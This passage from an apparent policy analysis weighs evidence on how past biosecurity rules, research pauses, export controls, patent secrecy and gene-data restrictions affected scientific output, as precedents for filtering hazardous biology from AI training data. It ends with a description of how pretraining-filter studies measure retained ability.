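Some later claims about collaboration have a weaker basis. The National Academies wrote that the select agent rules may reduce the number of collaborations and the size of research projects. Shurtleff and colleagues had earlier said nearly the same thing, but about the combined effect of the rules, safety precautions, scarce space and the physical difficulty of working in a pressurized suit. Much of that burden would remain if Congress repealed the rules.

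Most researchers still supported regulation. In a survey by Victoria Sutton, cited by Morse, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. They rated the security risk assessment as the most effective part of the system. The assessment is also one of the lighter requirements for scientists, who submit a form and fingerprints once every three years.

Many researchers worried about breaking a rule by accident and damaging their careers. Social Science Space's *Scared Straight Evidence Makes for Better Biosecurity Rules* (2016) quotes Sutton as saying that this fear kept them from concentrating on safety, which the rules were supposed to promote. She concluded that after five years the program had flaws that "may thwart it from achieving its statutory goals". An AI developer facing penalties for leaving dangerous text in a model would have a similar reason for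 caution, and might filter out much more than the law required.

### Destroyed collections and the French experience

The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that when the rules took effect, many curators destroyed their microbe collections rather than register. If they did, science lost strains that may be irreplaceable. Morse replies that the Select Agent Program worked hard to find new homes for unwanted collections. He adds that an unknown number had already disappeared for lack of steady funding, and that the cost of keeping collections under the new rules, rather than the rules themselves, may have led curators to destroy others. That distinction isn't very persuasive, because the rules raised the cost. But he is right that settling the dispute would take data on how many collections were lost, and when.

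Old collections can be valuable in ways their owners don't foresee. The museum of the Institut Pasteur in Paris still has sealed vials of Louis Pasteur's original anthrax vaccines. Sequencing the DNA of the bacteria in them might show what had weakened them, which is still unclear. Goossens (2024), in *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*, urges institutions to apply biosecurity rules to such material carefully, to avoid irreversible decisions they later regret. Removing text from a model is easier to reverse, because the developer can keep the text and train another model on it, though at considerable expense.

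Goossens worked on anthrax at the institute, which had a broad research program on the bacterium from 1986 to about 2015. He describes layers of French regulation added from the beginning of the century, calls their impact on anthrax research striking, and hopes that the institute will one day resume the work. His essay is personal and, he says, sometimes subjective. The history of one laboratory also isn't enough to determine how much of the decline came from regulation rather than changes in funding, staff or scientific interest. Still, his account suggests that the problems Americans complained about were not limited to American rules.

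Morse notes that Germany did not pass new biosecurity legislation after 2001 and continued to rely on older laws about laboratory safety and scientists' qualifications. Comparing German and American anthrax research might therefore help isolate the effect of the American rules, but the comparison would have to adjust for the enormous difference in funding.

### Later attempts to measure the cost

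Pandora Report's *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) applies a framework to the select agent rules and to policies on dual-use research that starts with a policy's direct costs, then traces their indirect effects and the consequences for US biodefense. This approach could capture losses that don't appear in a count of papers, such as a delayed vaccine, but estimating them requires assumptions about what scientists would otherwise have done.

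A study of ordinary laboratory safety has a stronger design. After a 2008 laboratory accident killed a research assistant at the University of California, the university greatly tightened its safety rules. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) compares "wet" laboratories, which handle chemicals and biological substances, with "dry" ones, which do theoretical and computational work. The wet laboratories' publication rates did not change significantly relative to those of the dry ones.

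This comparison is easier to interpret than the one between anthrax and *Klebsiella* because both groups belonged to the same university system and neither had a funding boom like the one in biodefense. It shows that stricter rules don't always measurably reduce output. But the California rules mostly changed how scientists worked. Those who had often used dangerous compounds could switch to others, while a scientist studying Ebola can't answer the same questions with a safer virus.

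## What dual-use research oversight and research pauses did

The select agent rules determine who may hold a dangerous pathogen. Other American policies govern what scientists may do with one, and they grew out of a 2011 dispute over two bird flu papers. That dispute is the closest precedent for removing knowledge from a model, because a federal panel asked two journals to publish the papers without their most useful details.

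### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of avian influenza had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know which mutations would let it spread among mammals. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that health agencies could then watch for those mutations in wild strains. Both groups made viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people, and submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*.

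The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that could be misused, reviewed the drafts but had no legal power over the journals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the board recommended publishing both papers without "certain details that could enable the direct misuse of the research". *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research on these grounds after submission.

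The sensitive details included the mutations, which surveillance laboratories needed, so the US government tried to devise a way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu scientists, health ministries and vaccine makers qualified, and then stop the details from spreading further. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly and favored publishing the full papers after a delay.

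When the NSABB met again in March, redaction was no longer realistic, and Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The board voted unanimously for full publication of a revised version of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before he sent his final manuscript abroad, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about half a year after the board had advised redaction.

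Redaction failed largely because there was no system for verified access. Nobody had shown that the details were harmless, and a third of the voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full. An AI developer is better placed than the journals were because it can set access for each account. But it would still have to decide who qualifies, and if a removal mandate took effect before anyone had decided that, surveillance laboratories would lose access too.

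### How dual-use review works

Shortly after the March vote, the US government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) in the projects it funds. A second policy, in September 2014, set out what universities and other institutions had to do. Both applied only to research with one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and only if scientists could reasonably expect it to have one of seven effects:

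- making the agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Suppose a microbiologist wants to know which mutations help the plague bacterium survive an antibiotic. The bacterium is on the list, and antibiotic resistance is one of the seven effects, so she has to refer the project to her university's review committee. The committee decides whether the project counts as DURC. If it does, the funding agency weighs the risks and benefits and reviews a plan to reduce the risks. The agency can refuse funding if no plan is good enough.

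A mitigation plan might have a researcher use a weakened strain or warn a journal before submitting a paper. It can also restrict who enters the laboratory or handles the materials, and tighten cybersecurity. These measures go beyond the work of the biosafety committees that most research universities already had. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* explains that those committees grew out of the 1976 genetic engineering guidelines and were mainly meant to prevent accidents.

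A 2013 framework set a stricter test for H5N1 research that might create a pandemic virus. Officials above the funding agency had to confirm that a proposal met seven conditions. One was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers this the most important, since a virus that would never arise naturally could cause an outbreak only by escaping from the research program that made it. Another condition was that the researchers expected to share their results broadly. Within a year of the H5N1 dispute, the government was trying to stop dangerous experiments before they began and to publish the results of the rest.

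### The pause of 2014 to 2017

In 2014 federal laboratories disclosed that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved a virus that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous. But they led the White House to pause new funding that October for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

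The pause was narrow as written. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* exempted tests of naturally occurring viruses unless they were likely to make the viruses more dangerous. Agency heads could also grant exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

The letters that stopped the work covered more than the pause did. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, said her letter covered projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses, KCUR (2014) reported. By late November the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had written to all the recipients to clarify that the pause did not apply to surveillance or to routine study of natural strains, according to the NSABB (2014) minutes. The minutes also show that researchers had about 90 days to submit material on whether the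 pause covered their work. The letters could therefore have held up flu surveillance at the start of the winter season, during the few weeks officials took to correct the mistake.

Ordinary laboratory mice don't catch MERS, so researchers had no convenient animal in which to test vaccines and drugs. One solution is to adapt the virus to mice, but the pause covered this work because it makes the virus more harmful to a mammal. Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland called it "potentially the worst time" for a pause, because MERS cases were still appearing. Officials seem to have accepted this argument, since NIH's main example when it described exceptions to the board in November was work on MERS and SARS animal models.

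NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. The final number was 21, according to Francis Collins, then the NIH director, whose figures appear in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Ten of the 21, all on flu or MERS, received exceptions over the following years. The government had expected to write a new policy in about a year, but the pause lasted 38 months, until December 2017.

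The pause was narrow. It affected 21 projects in the whole federal research portfolio, and nearly half of those were later exempted. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture concluded that none of their own projects were covered. But the pause lasted three years, which is most of a doctorate, and the coronavirus researcher Mark Denison told the NSABB that the effect on the few laboratories involved was significant.

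Scientists also disagreed about what the research was worth. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer approaches. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research can be done safely and that its results are too unpredictable for such an assessment to be accurate. If the benefits are that hard to predict, it is also hard to show that science lost much because of the pause.

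The pause's effect on publications is hard to measure. Twenty-one projects would produce too few papers to noticeably change the volume of influenza research, and papers delayed by the pause would have begun to appear shortly before COVID-19 greatly increased coronavirus research. The claims that the pause damaged MERS and flu research come from the affected scientists. Their accounts of which experiments stopped are credible, but they can't establish whether any vaccine or drug arrived later as a result.

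### The same seven effects without the list

When the pause ended, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens. Reason (2025) wrote that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The panel never reviewed NIH-funded experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics thought it should have, but NIH officials argued that this work fell outside the policy's definition.

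In May 2024 the Biden administration combined oversight of dual-use research of concern (DURC) and pandemic pathogens in a single policy. According to The Dispatch, researchers would notify their funding agency and agree on a mitigation plan, which the agency had to approve. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) describe the policy as "quickly rescinded". On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement and told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

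The order defined such research by almost the same seven effects as the 2012 policy but dropped the list of 15 agents. Research on any pathogen or toxin could now qualify if it might have "significant societal consequences". NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated June 18, gave grant recipients 12 days to review all their projects and said NIH would not consider requests for exceptions.

The suspensions that followed heavily affected research on tuberculosis, which had never been on the list. Treatment Action Group (2025), an advocacy organization, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Twelve of the tuberculosis projects were included because of the effect concerning resistance to treatment or detection.

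To learn how a tuberculosis drug works, a microbiologist can expose the bacteria to it, collect the survivors and look for the genes that have changed. This is a standard way to find a drug's target and anticipate resistance in patients. But it can also be described literally as making bacteria resistant to treatment. In a letter backed by 40 organizations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) complained that NIH had halted experiments that tuberculosis researchers had conducted safely for more than 40 years (ASM, 2025).

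NIH's experts had disagreed about the scope. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that the agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that reviewers had considered safe. NIH's account, reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, is that staff were asked for every project that might meet the definition and wrongly shortened the list. Both accounts could be true, because the reviewers were judging whether the research was dangerous, while Memoli wanted every project the wording might cover.

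| | Voluntary H5N1 pause | Federal funding pause | NIH suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2012 | October 2014 | Summer 2025 |
| Agents covered | H5N1 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any pathogen or toxin |
| Scale | 39 researchers signed | 21 projects | More than 40 awards, with 172 more flagged |
| Exceptions | Not applicable | 10 projects | NIH accepted no requests |
| Expected length | 60 days | About a year | Until a new policy, due in 2025 |
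| Actual length | One year | 38 months | Still in force in late July 2026 |

The defense that worked fairly well for the 2014 pause is much weaker for the 2025 suspensions, which were broad, had no exceptions process, and covered work on a disease that kills more than a million people a year.

### The 2026 policy

The replacement finally appeared on July 20, 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it again defines by the seven effects and the possibility of significant harm to society. Research that could have such effects is eligible for funding only after an independent federal board reviews it. The policy describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one.

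Every scientist who applies for federal life-science funding must state in writing whether her proposal falls into either category. If it might, she and her university's review committee prepare an initial analysis. If the agency is considering funding the proposal, they then prepare a full assessment and mitigation plan. The board should then make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for an expedited review in an emergency. If her work later turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

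The government was supposed to set up the board by October 18 and publish detailed guidance by November 17. It is unclear whether it met either deadline. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that the flagged projects would remain paused until the board and guidance were in place. By then some laboratories had been waiting for about a year.

The government says it does not intend to impede basic research and that the policy doesn't prohibit the development of vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures. The ASM disagrees, and told CIDRAP that the policy's broad categories could hinder the response to future outbreaks (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The ASM represents the people whose work the policy restricts, so the view of Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued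 for stricter controls, may be more informative. He cautiously welcomed the 2025 order but said the new policy's possible implementations "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

### Do vague definitions deter research?

The 2026 policy gives scientists a strong reason to treat doubtful cases as dangerous. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered, and a scientist who fails to recognize dangerous research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy provides no similar check on scientists who refer harmless projects.

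A rough calculation shows how much caution this could produce. Let *p* be the probability that officials would consider a project covered, and *q* the probability that they would discover a mistaken denial. Suppose that referring the project costs three months of delay and that the penalty is the full 60 months without funding. Referral is the cheaper choice when

60 × *p* × *q* > 3, or *p* > 1 / (20*q*).

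If officials always discovered mistakes, it would make sense to refer any project with more than a 5% chance of being covered. If they discovered only a quarter of them, the threshold would be 20%. The true thresholds are probably higher, because actual penalties might be milder and a referral involves paperwork and could end in refusal. A scientist can also avoid both the referral and the penalty by studying something else. A count of suspended projects would not include the one she gave up, because she never proposed it.

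It is uncertain whether many scientists do this. The ASM warned in its letter that the suspensions "threaten to drive researchers out of scientific fields", but it gave no figures. The best evidence that vague wording causes harm is that officials in 2014 stopped flu surveillance that their own rule exempted, and in 2025 suspended tuberculosis research that their own experts considered safe. These direct halts to legitimate work are easier to establish than an effect on what scientists choose to study.

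Vague rules also increase the number of reviews needed to find each project of concern. If a review takes *h* hours and a share *s* of the reviewed projects are of concern, reviewers spend *h*/*s* hours for each one they find. Based on the bioRxiv analysis described earlier, about 1% of biology preprints might be flagged for dual-use content. If the same were true of grant proposals and an initial check took half an hour, scientists would spend 50 hours on checks for each proposal flagged. If only one in ten flagged proposals were of concern, they would spend 500 hours for each proposal of concern, not counting full assessments.

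That might be justified if it prevents a pandemic. Finding few dangerous projects also doesn't prove that review is useless, because scientists may have dropped their most dangerous ideas before anyone reviewed them, or reviewers may have missed them. Only a handful of projects reached the Health and Human Services panel after 2017, perhaps because very little research was dangerous, or because agencies referred too little of it.

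## What export controls and secrecy did to output and collaboration

The select agent rules and dual-use review govern what scientists do with pathogens, but export controls can also govern what they tell each other. In *The War on Terrorism Affects the Academy* (2004), Keith, then a senior lawyer at MIT, wrote that the bioterrorism laws of 2001 and 2002 focus on who may take part in certain research and how laboratories secure it, whereas export controls sometimes restrict the sharing of information. She warned that careless use of these laws could make the United States lose its lead in science.

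### How export controls reach a laboratory

The US Commerce Department controls exports of most goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its list includes dangerous pathogens and toxins, some of their genetic material, and equipment such as large fermenters and aerosol chambers. The biological entries largely follow the lists of the Australia Group, an informal association of about 40 governments that formed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. The group has no legal power. Its members agree on common lists and enforce them through their own licensing systems, so that a buyer refused by one country can't simply go to another.

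The controls also cover technology, meaning the information needed to develop or produce a controlled item, such as unpublished instructions for making a toxin in quantity. Emailing this information to a colleague abroad is an export. Explaining it to a foreign postdoctoral researcher in a US laboratory also counts, because US law treats the conversation as a "deemed export" to the researcher's country. The university needs a license if it would need one to send the same information to the country where the researcher most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. US permanent residents and people with refugee status are exempt.

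American research would be very hard to run if this rule covered everything scientists discuss in a laboratory. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports that people born abroad earn 39% of American PhDs in science and engineering. Universities avoid most of the problem through the fundamental research exclusion. Export rules don't apply to information from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons. The rules also don't cover information that is already published. The principle goes back to a 1985 directive from President Reagan, under which the government should classify fundamental research results if it needs to control them and otherwise leave them unrestricted.

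The exclusion covers information but not materials, so a scientist needs a license to ship a controlled bacterium even if everything known about it has been published. It generally doesn't cover confidential know-how that a company shares with a university for a project. A scientist also loses the exclusion by giving a sponsor the right to block publication, although the sponsor may review a draft to protect a patent or its own secrets. Other countries set different limits. The Dutch government, for example, made Ron Fouchier get a license for his bird flu manuscript.

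Anyone drafting a removal mandate would have to decide whether to copy this exclusion. Language models learn mostly from public text, so a mandate that exempted published research would remove very little. Without the exemption, it would restrict a use of published science, which American export rules have avoided for about forty years. China has also avoided this so far. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases.

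### What happened to collaboration with China

The effect of deemed export licensing on science is hard to measure. A professor who hires an American to avoid the paperwork leaves no record of the foreign applicant who would otherwise have got the job. The effect of the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need special licenses to receive American goods and technology, is also hard to measure. The list includes several Chinese universities, but American scientists can still write papers with colleagues there if they share only information the export rules don't cover. Much of any lost collaboration would therefore come from caution, and scientists had other reasons to be cautious in the same years, so the list's effect is hard to separate from theirs.

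In August 2018 Francis Collins, the NIH director, wrote to American universities about foreign influence on research and undisclosed foreign funding. The investigations that followed mostly concerned scientists who had failed to report foreign support on grant applications. They were not export controls, and collaboration with China remained legal. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved 214 scientists from at least 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned resources or activities in China. Some scientists lost funding or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigations.

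Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, looked for effects on a much larger group, 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. They compared this group with 78,086 scientists who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. They followed both groups from 2015 to 2021 and counted 2019 as the first year the investigations could have affected publications.

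The scientists with Chinese collaborators were more productive to begin with. They averaged 5.9 papers a year in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, while the control group averaged 3.0. Jia and colleagues therefore compared changes rather than levels, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the group with ties to China) − (change in the control group).

On a logarithmic scale, citations to PubMed papers fell by 0.97 among scientists with ties to China and by 0.88 in the control group, a difference of 0.09, or about 9%. Citations fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to attract them. After balancing the groups on earlier productivity and Asian heritage, Jia and colleagues estimated that citations to scientists with ties to China fell by 10.1% relative to the control group, and their number of papers by 2.1%. These scientists did not make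 up the loss by working with people elsewhere.

The 214 scientists known to have been investigated would make up only 0.6% of the group with ties to China, so even if all of them had stopped publishing, they would explain only a small part of the loss. The loss was about the same at universities with publicly known investigations as at others. Of 12 scientists interviewed, two said that the NIH had suspended their funding, which nearly closed one laboratory. Others had dropped Chinese partners because a paperwork mistake might bring scrutiny, or because they had to keep asking administrators about changing rules. Some had moved to new research topics.

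The citation figure is harder to interpret than the count of papers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that citations could fall because the work got worse or because other scientists became reluctant to cite it. Flynn and colleagues found that the share of references to American papers in Chinese publications fell by 4 to 7% after 2016. Scientists with collaborators in China probably had more readers there, so some of the drop in their citations may reflect Chinese scientists citing American work less, rather than a decline in its quality.

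The pandemic could also explain the decline, since China's travel restrictions made collaboration difficult. Losses were larger in fields with more US–China collaboration, but the pandemic could have produced that pattern too. The decline began in 2019, which is better evidence against the pandemic explanation.

### The effect on Chinese science

From November 2018 to early 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which prosecutors often charged scientists with failing to disclose Chinese affiliations and income instead. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compares researchers in China who had often worked with Americans and never with Europeans to those who had often worked with Europeans and never with Americans. The researchers with American partners lost about 6% of their citations and 9% of their papers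 in top journals, but their total number of papers fell only slightly.

Chinese researchers lost about four times as many top-journal papers as their American co-authors' share of the work would suggest, so losing one American from a team of four meant losing roughly a whole paper rather than a quarter of one. Aghion and colleagues estimate that without the new restrictions, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021 rather than 60,000. This rough calculation applies the result for heavily affected researchers to the whole country. The estimates also combine the effects of all the American restrictions that began in 2018, including the NIH investigations.

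Flynn and colleagues compared researchers in China who had relied heavily on American papers with similar researchers who had relied on British ones, and found no significant difference in later output. This is compatible with the results for co-authors, because Flynn and colleagues counted papers, and Aghion and colleagues also found little change in that count. A scientist whose American partner withdraws may also lose skills, equipment and ideas, whereas one who cites fewer American papers can still read them when she needs to. A virologist with a filtered model could likewise still read the papers she needs.

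Using CVs that researchers had posted online, Flynn and colleagues also found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15% less likely to enter an American PhD program between 2016 and 2019, and often went to other English-speaking countries instead. The shift included ethnically Chinese students who did not come from China. Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States published 2 to 6% less than matched colleagues and became 7% more likely to stop publishing.

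A 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at top American universities, which Aghion and colleagues cite, helps explain these results. Among scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason was that they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative.

All of these losses occurred while the published literature remained open. They came from losing partners, students and funding, and from fear of accusation. A removal mandate would not directly expose scientists to any of these, because its penalties would fall on AI developers.

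### German science during the First World War

The First World War came closer to cutting scientists off from knowledge itself. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured journal delays using the stamps Harvard's librarians put on each issue when it arrived. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive. By 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. *Nature*, published in Britain, an American ally, was never more than about a month late in the years they checked. After the war, Allied scientists also barred Germans and Austrians from most international conferences, and they did not formally end the boycott until 1926.

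The share of citations that scientists gave to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% because of the war. They probably did not know about the newer papers. Hostility would probably have reduced citations to the enemy's prewar papers too, but scientists kept citing those at normal rates.

Iaria and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that had not. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research. Before the war, 32% of their citations to leading research were to work from enemy countries, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published 33% fewer papers relative to the biologists. For physicists in Italy, who depended even more on enemy research, the estimated loss was 55% relative to a field that had drawn its leading research entirely from home.

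Most of the war's other disruptions to science don't explain this pattern. The result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who had done much of the weapons work, when they adjusted for wartime deaths, and when they compared fields within the same camp. However, the estimates combine the effects of losing journals with those of losing conferences and personal contact. Scientists who relied on foreign research had not recovered their relative productivity by 1930, several years after German journals were again reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war.

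The losses depended on the quality of the missing research. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers from the enemy camp lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists also lost more than their colleagues. A filter that removed a small share of biology papers could therefore do considerable harm if that share included the most important ones.

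### Inventions under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. They risked two years in prison if they disclosed their inventions without permission, and they could not get patents until the orders ended. About one in 25 applications became secret during the war, but in radar the share reached 61% in the peak year. The government lifted nearly all of the orders in November 1945.

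In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) found that the secrecy worked. Inventors often coin words for new things, so he looked for words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Use of these words in other patents and in books jumped in 1945, when the secrecy ended. The chemical company Du Pont's product catalogs for 1944 and 1946 included about 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents but almost none of those from secret patents. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

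Gross also found that the more of a company's wartime applications in a technology became secret, the less likely it was to patent in that technology afterward. He estimates that, after allowing for prewar records, a company whose applications were all secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that technology in the late 1940s than one with almost no secret applications. The gap was 40 points for companies without government research contracts and 67 points for small companies. Across all companies, the gap was still 25 points in the late 1950s, more than a decade after the orders ended.

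These figures are weak evidence about the effects of lost knowledge, because each company still knew about its own inventions. It had lost the chance to patent and sell them, and may have invested elsewhere or switched to trade secrets. A removal mandate would not prevent companies from patenting or selling their inventions.

Later inventors' use of the secret work is a better comparison. Because the orders mostly ended together, an application from 1940 stayed secret for about five years and one from early 1945 for only months. Gross compared secret patents with other patents from the same year and technology. Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Most of the difference came from inventions made three or four years after the original, and it faded after that. Inventors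 seem to have lost a few years of follow-up work without permanently forgetting the ideas.

Gross found no such effect for patents held by government contractors. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with people who needed them, especially military suppliers, and this sharing may have kept follow-up work going. But the government was also a guaranteed customer for contractors, so it is hard to know how much the sharing helped.

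### Readable genes with restrictions on use

The private company Celera withheld much less. Between 1999 and 2001 it sequenced the human genome in competition with the public Human Genome Project, which released its data within 24 hours. Of about 28,000 known genes, 1,682 appeared only in Celera's draft when the two published in 2001. By 2003 the public project had sequenced those genes too, which made them free for anyone to use.

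Until then anyone could view Celera's sequences online or order them on a free DVD. Academics could use them in noncommercial research and publish the results. But nobody could redistribute the data, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a license. Some drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed each gene through 2009. Celera's genes averaged 1.2 publications from 2001 onward, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. The public project had given priority to genes of known medical importance, so the genes it left to Celera may have been less promising, and Celera's restrictions probably don't explain the whole gap.

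Williams compared each gene before and after it became public. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Scientists had shown about equal interest in both sets before 2001, so the extra year of restriction was the main difference between them. Across her tests, Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

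The rate of new papers on a gene rose to its normal level as soon as the gene became public. But knowledge of how the genes released in 2003 affect the body remained roughly a year behind knowledge of those released in 2002.

The drop in academic research is surprising, since academics could use the data for free. Some may have hoped to commercialize their discoveries or disliked the paperwork. Others may have chosen another gene, since there were thousands to study. If so, part of the 20 to 30% drop was work that moved to other genes, and science as a whole lost less. Williams also points out that Celera's entry may have sped up sequencing overall, so her estimate doesn't show that science would have been better off without the company.

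### Why removal from a model withholds less

| Restriction | What scientists could still get | Estimated loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War and boycott | Older papers, and new ones after long delays | 33% fewer papers by American biochemists, relative to biologists | None by 1930, in relative terms |
| Patent secrecy | Earlier published work, but not the secret inventions | Fewer follow-up inventions | Follow-up work recovered within years, but some companies stayed away from affected technologies |
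| Celera's gene data | All the sequences, with limits on commercial use and redistribution | 20 to 30% less research and product development on affected genes | New research resumed but did not catch up |
| NIH investigations | All published work, and legal collaboration | 10% fewer citations and 2% fewer papers | Unknown after 2021 |

These losses aren't directly comparable, because some are in papers per scientist and others are in inventions that build on a patent, research per gene or citations. The size of the losses also doesn't closely match how much knowledge was inaccessible. Research on Celera's genes fell by a fifth or more, even though its data were readable throughout.

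For most scientists, removing knowledge from an AI model would be a weaker restriction than any of these. In 1917 an American might have waited a year and a half for a German paper. A secrecy order kept other inventors from knowing that an invention existed. A company using Celera's data needed a license before it could sell a test. If knowledge of how viruses escape antibodies were removed from a model, a virologist could still read a paper on the subject the day it appeared, build on it, sell a vaccine based on it and discuss it with a colleague in Beijing. She could also paste the paper into the model, unless an outside filter blocked the exchange.

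However, she can only paste in a paper she has already found. Iaria and colleagues note that getting hold of research has become easy since the early twentieth century, and that the main difficulty now is finding the best work among the millions of papers published each year. Scientists increasingly use AI for this search. A model with a search tool could still find the relevant papers, but if it knew little about the subject, it might search badly or miss a connection between two papers. The Celera case suggests that even a modest inconvenience can lead scientists to study other questions, although Celera's restrictions also threatened the scientists' profits.

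A removal mandate would also last longer than the secrecy orders or Celera's restrictions. Those ended within about five years, and everyone then got the withheld knowledge. A mandate might have no end date, so scientists would not get the chance to catch up.

Removal could reduce output by more than the 33% lost in American biochemistry, relative to what scientists could have produced with unrestricted models, even though removal would take much less away from them. The biochemists' loss was a fall from what they could already do, while removal would mainly withhold an improvement. If unrestricted models doubled the output of most biologists, and filtered models gave virologists no help at all, virologists would produce half as much as they could have. They would still produce as much as they did before AI, and they would still have every paper. This is an extreme case, because a filtered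 model would still help with statistics, programming and most of biology.

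## What filtering does to a model's other biology abilities

Researchers test how much a filtered model can still help with permitted biology by training two models that differ only in whether their data was filtered. Several groups have done this since 2025, using models much smaller than the ones scientists now rely on. The filtered models mostly kept their general knowledge and basic biology. They did worse at virology in every study that measured it, but most of the studies of language models either didn't measure it or counted the loss as a success.

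### Scores, thresholds and replacements

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic followed a typical procedure in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). A classifier scored every document in the training data for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold. They drew on a larger pool of text to keep the filtered set as big as the unfiltered one, because a model trained on less text might do worse for that reason alone. Then they trained a model from scratch on each set and tested both.

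The forbidden subjects were represented by WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to weapons work but not dangerous in itself. For permitted subjects the researchers used prose, computer code, mathematics and MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, and they scored its biology and chemistry questions separately. Someone guessing at random would get 25% on either exam, so they calculated the share of a model's ability that survived as

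(accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%).

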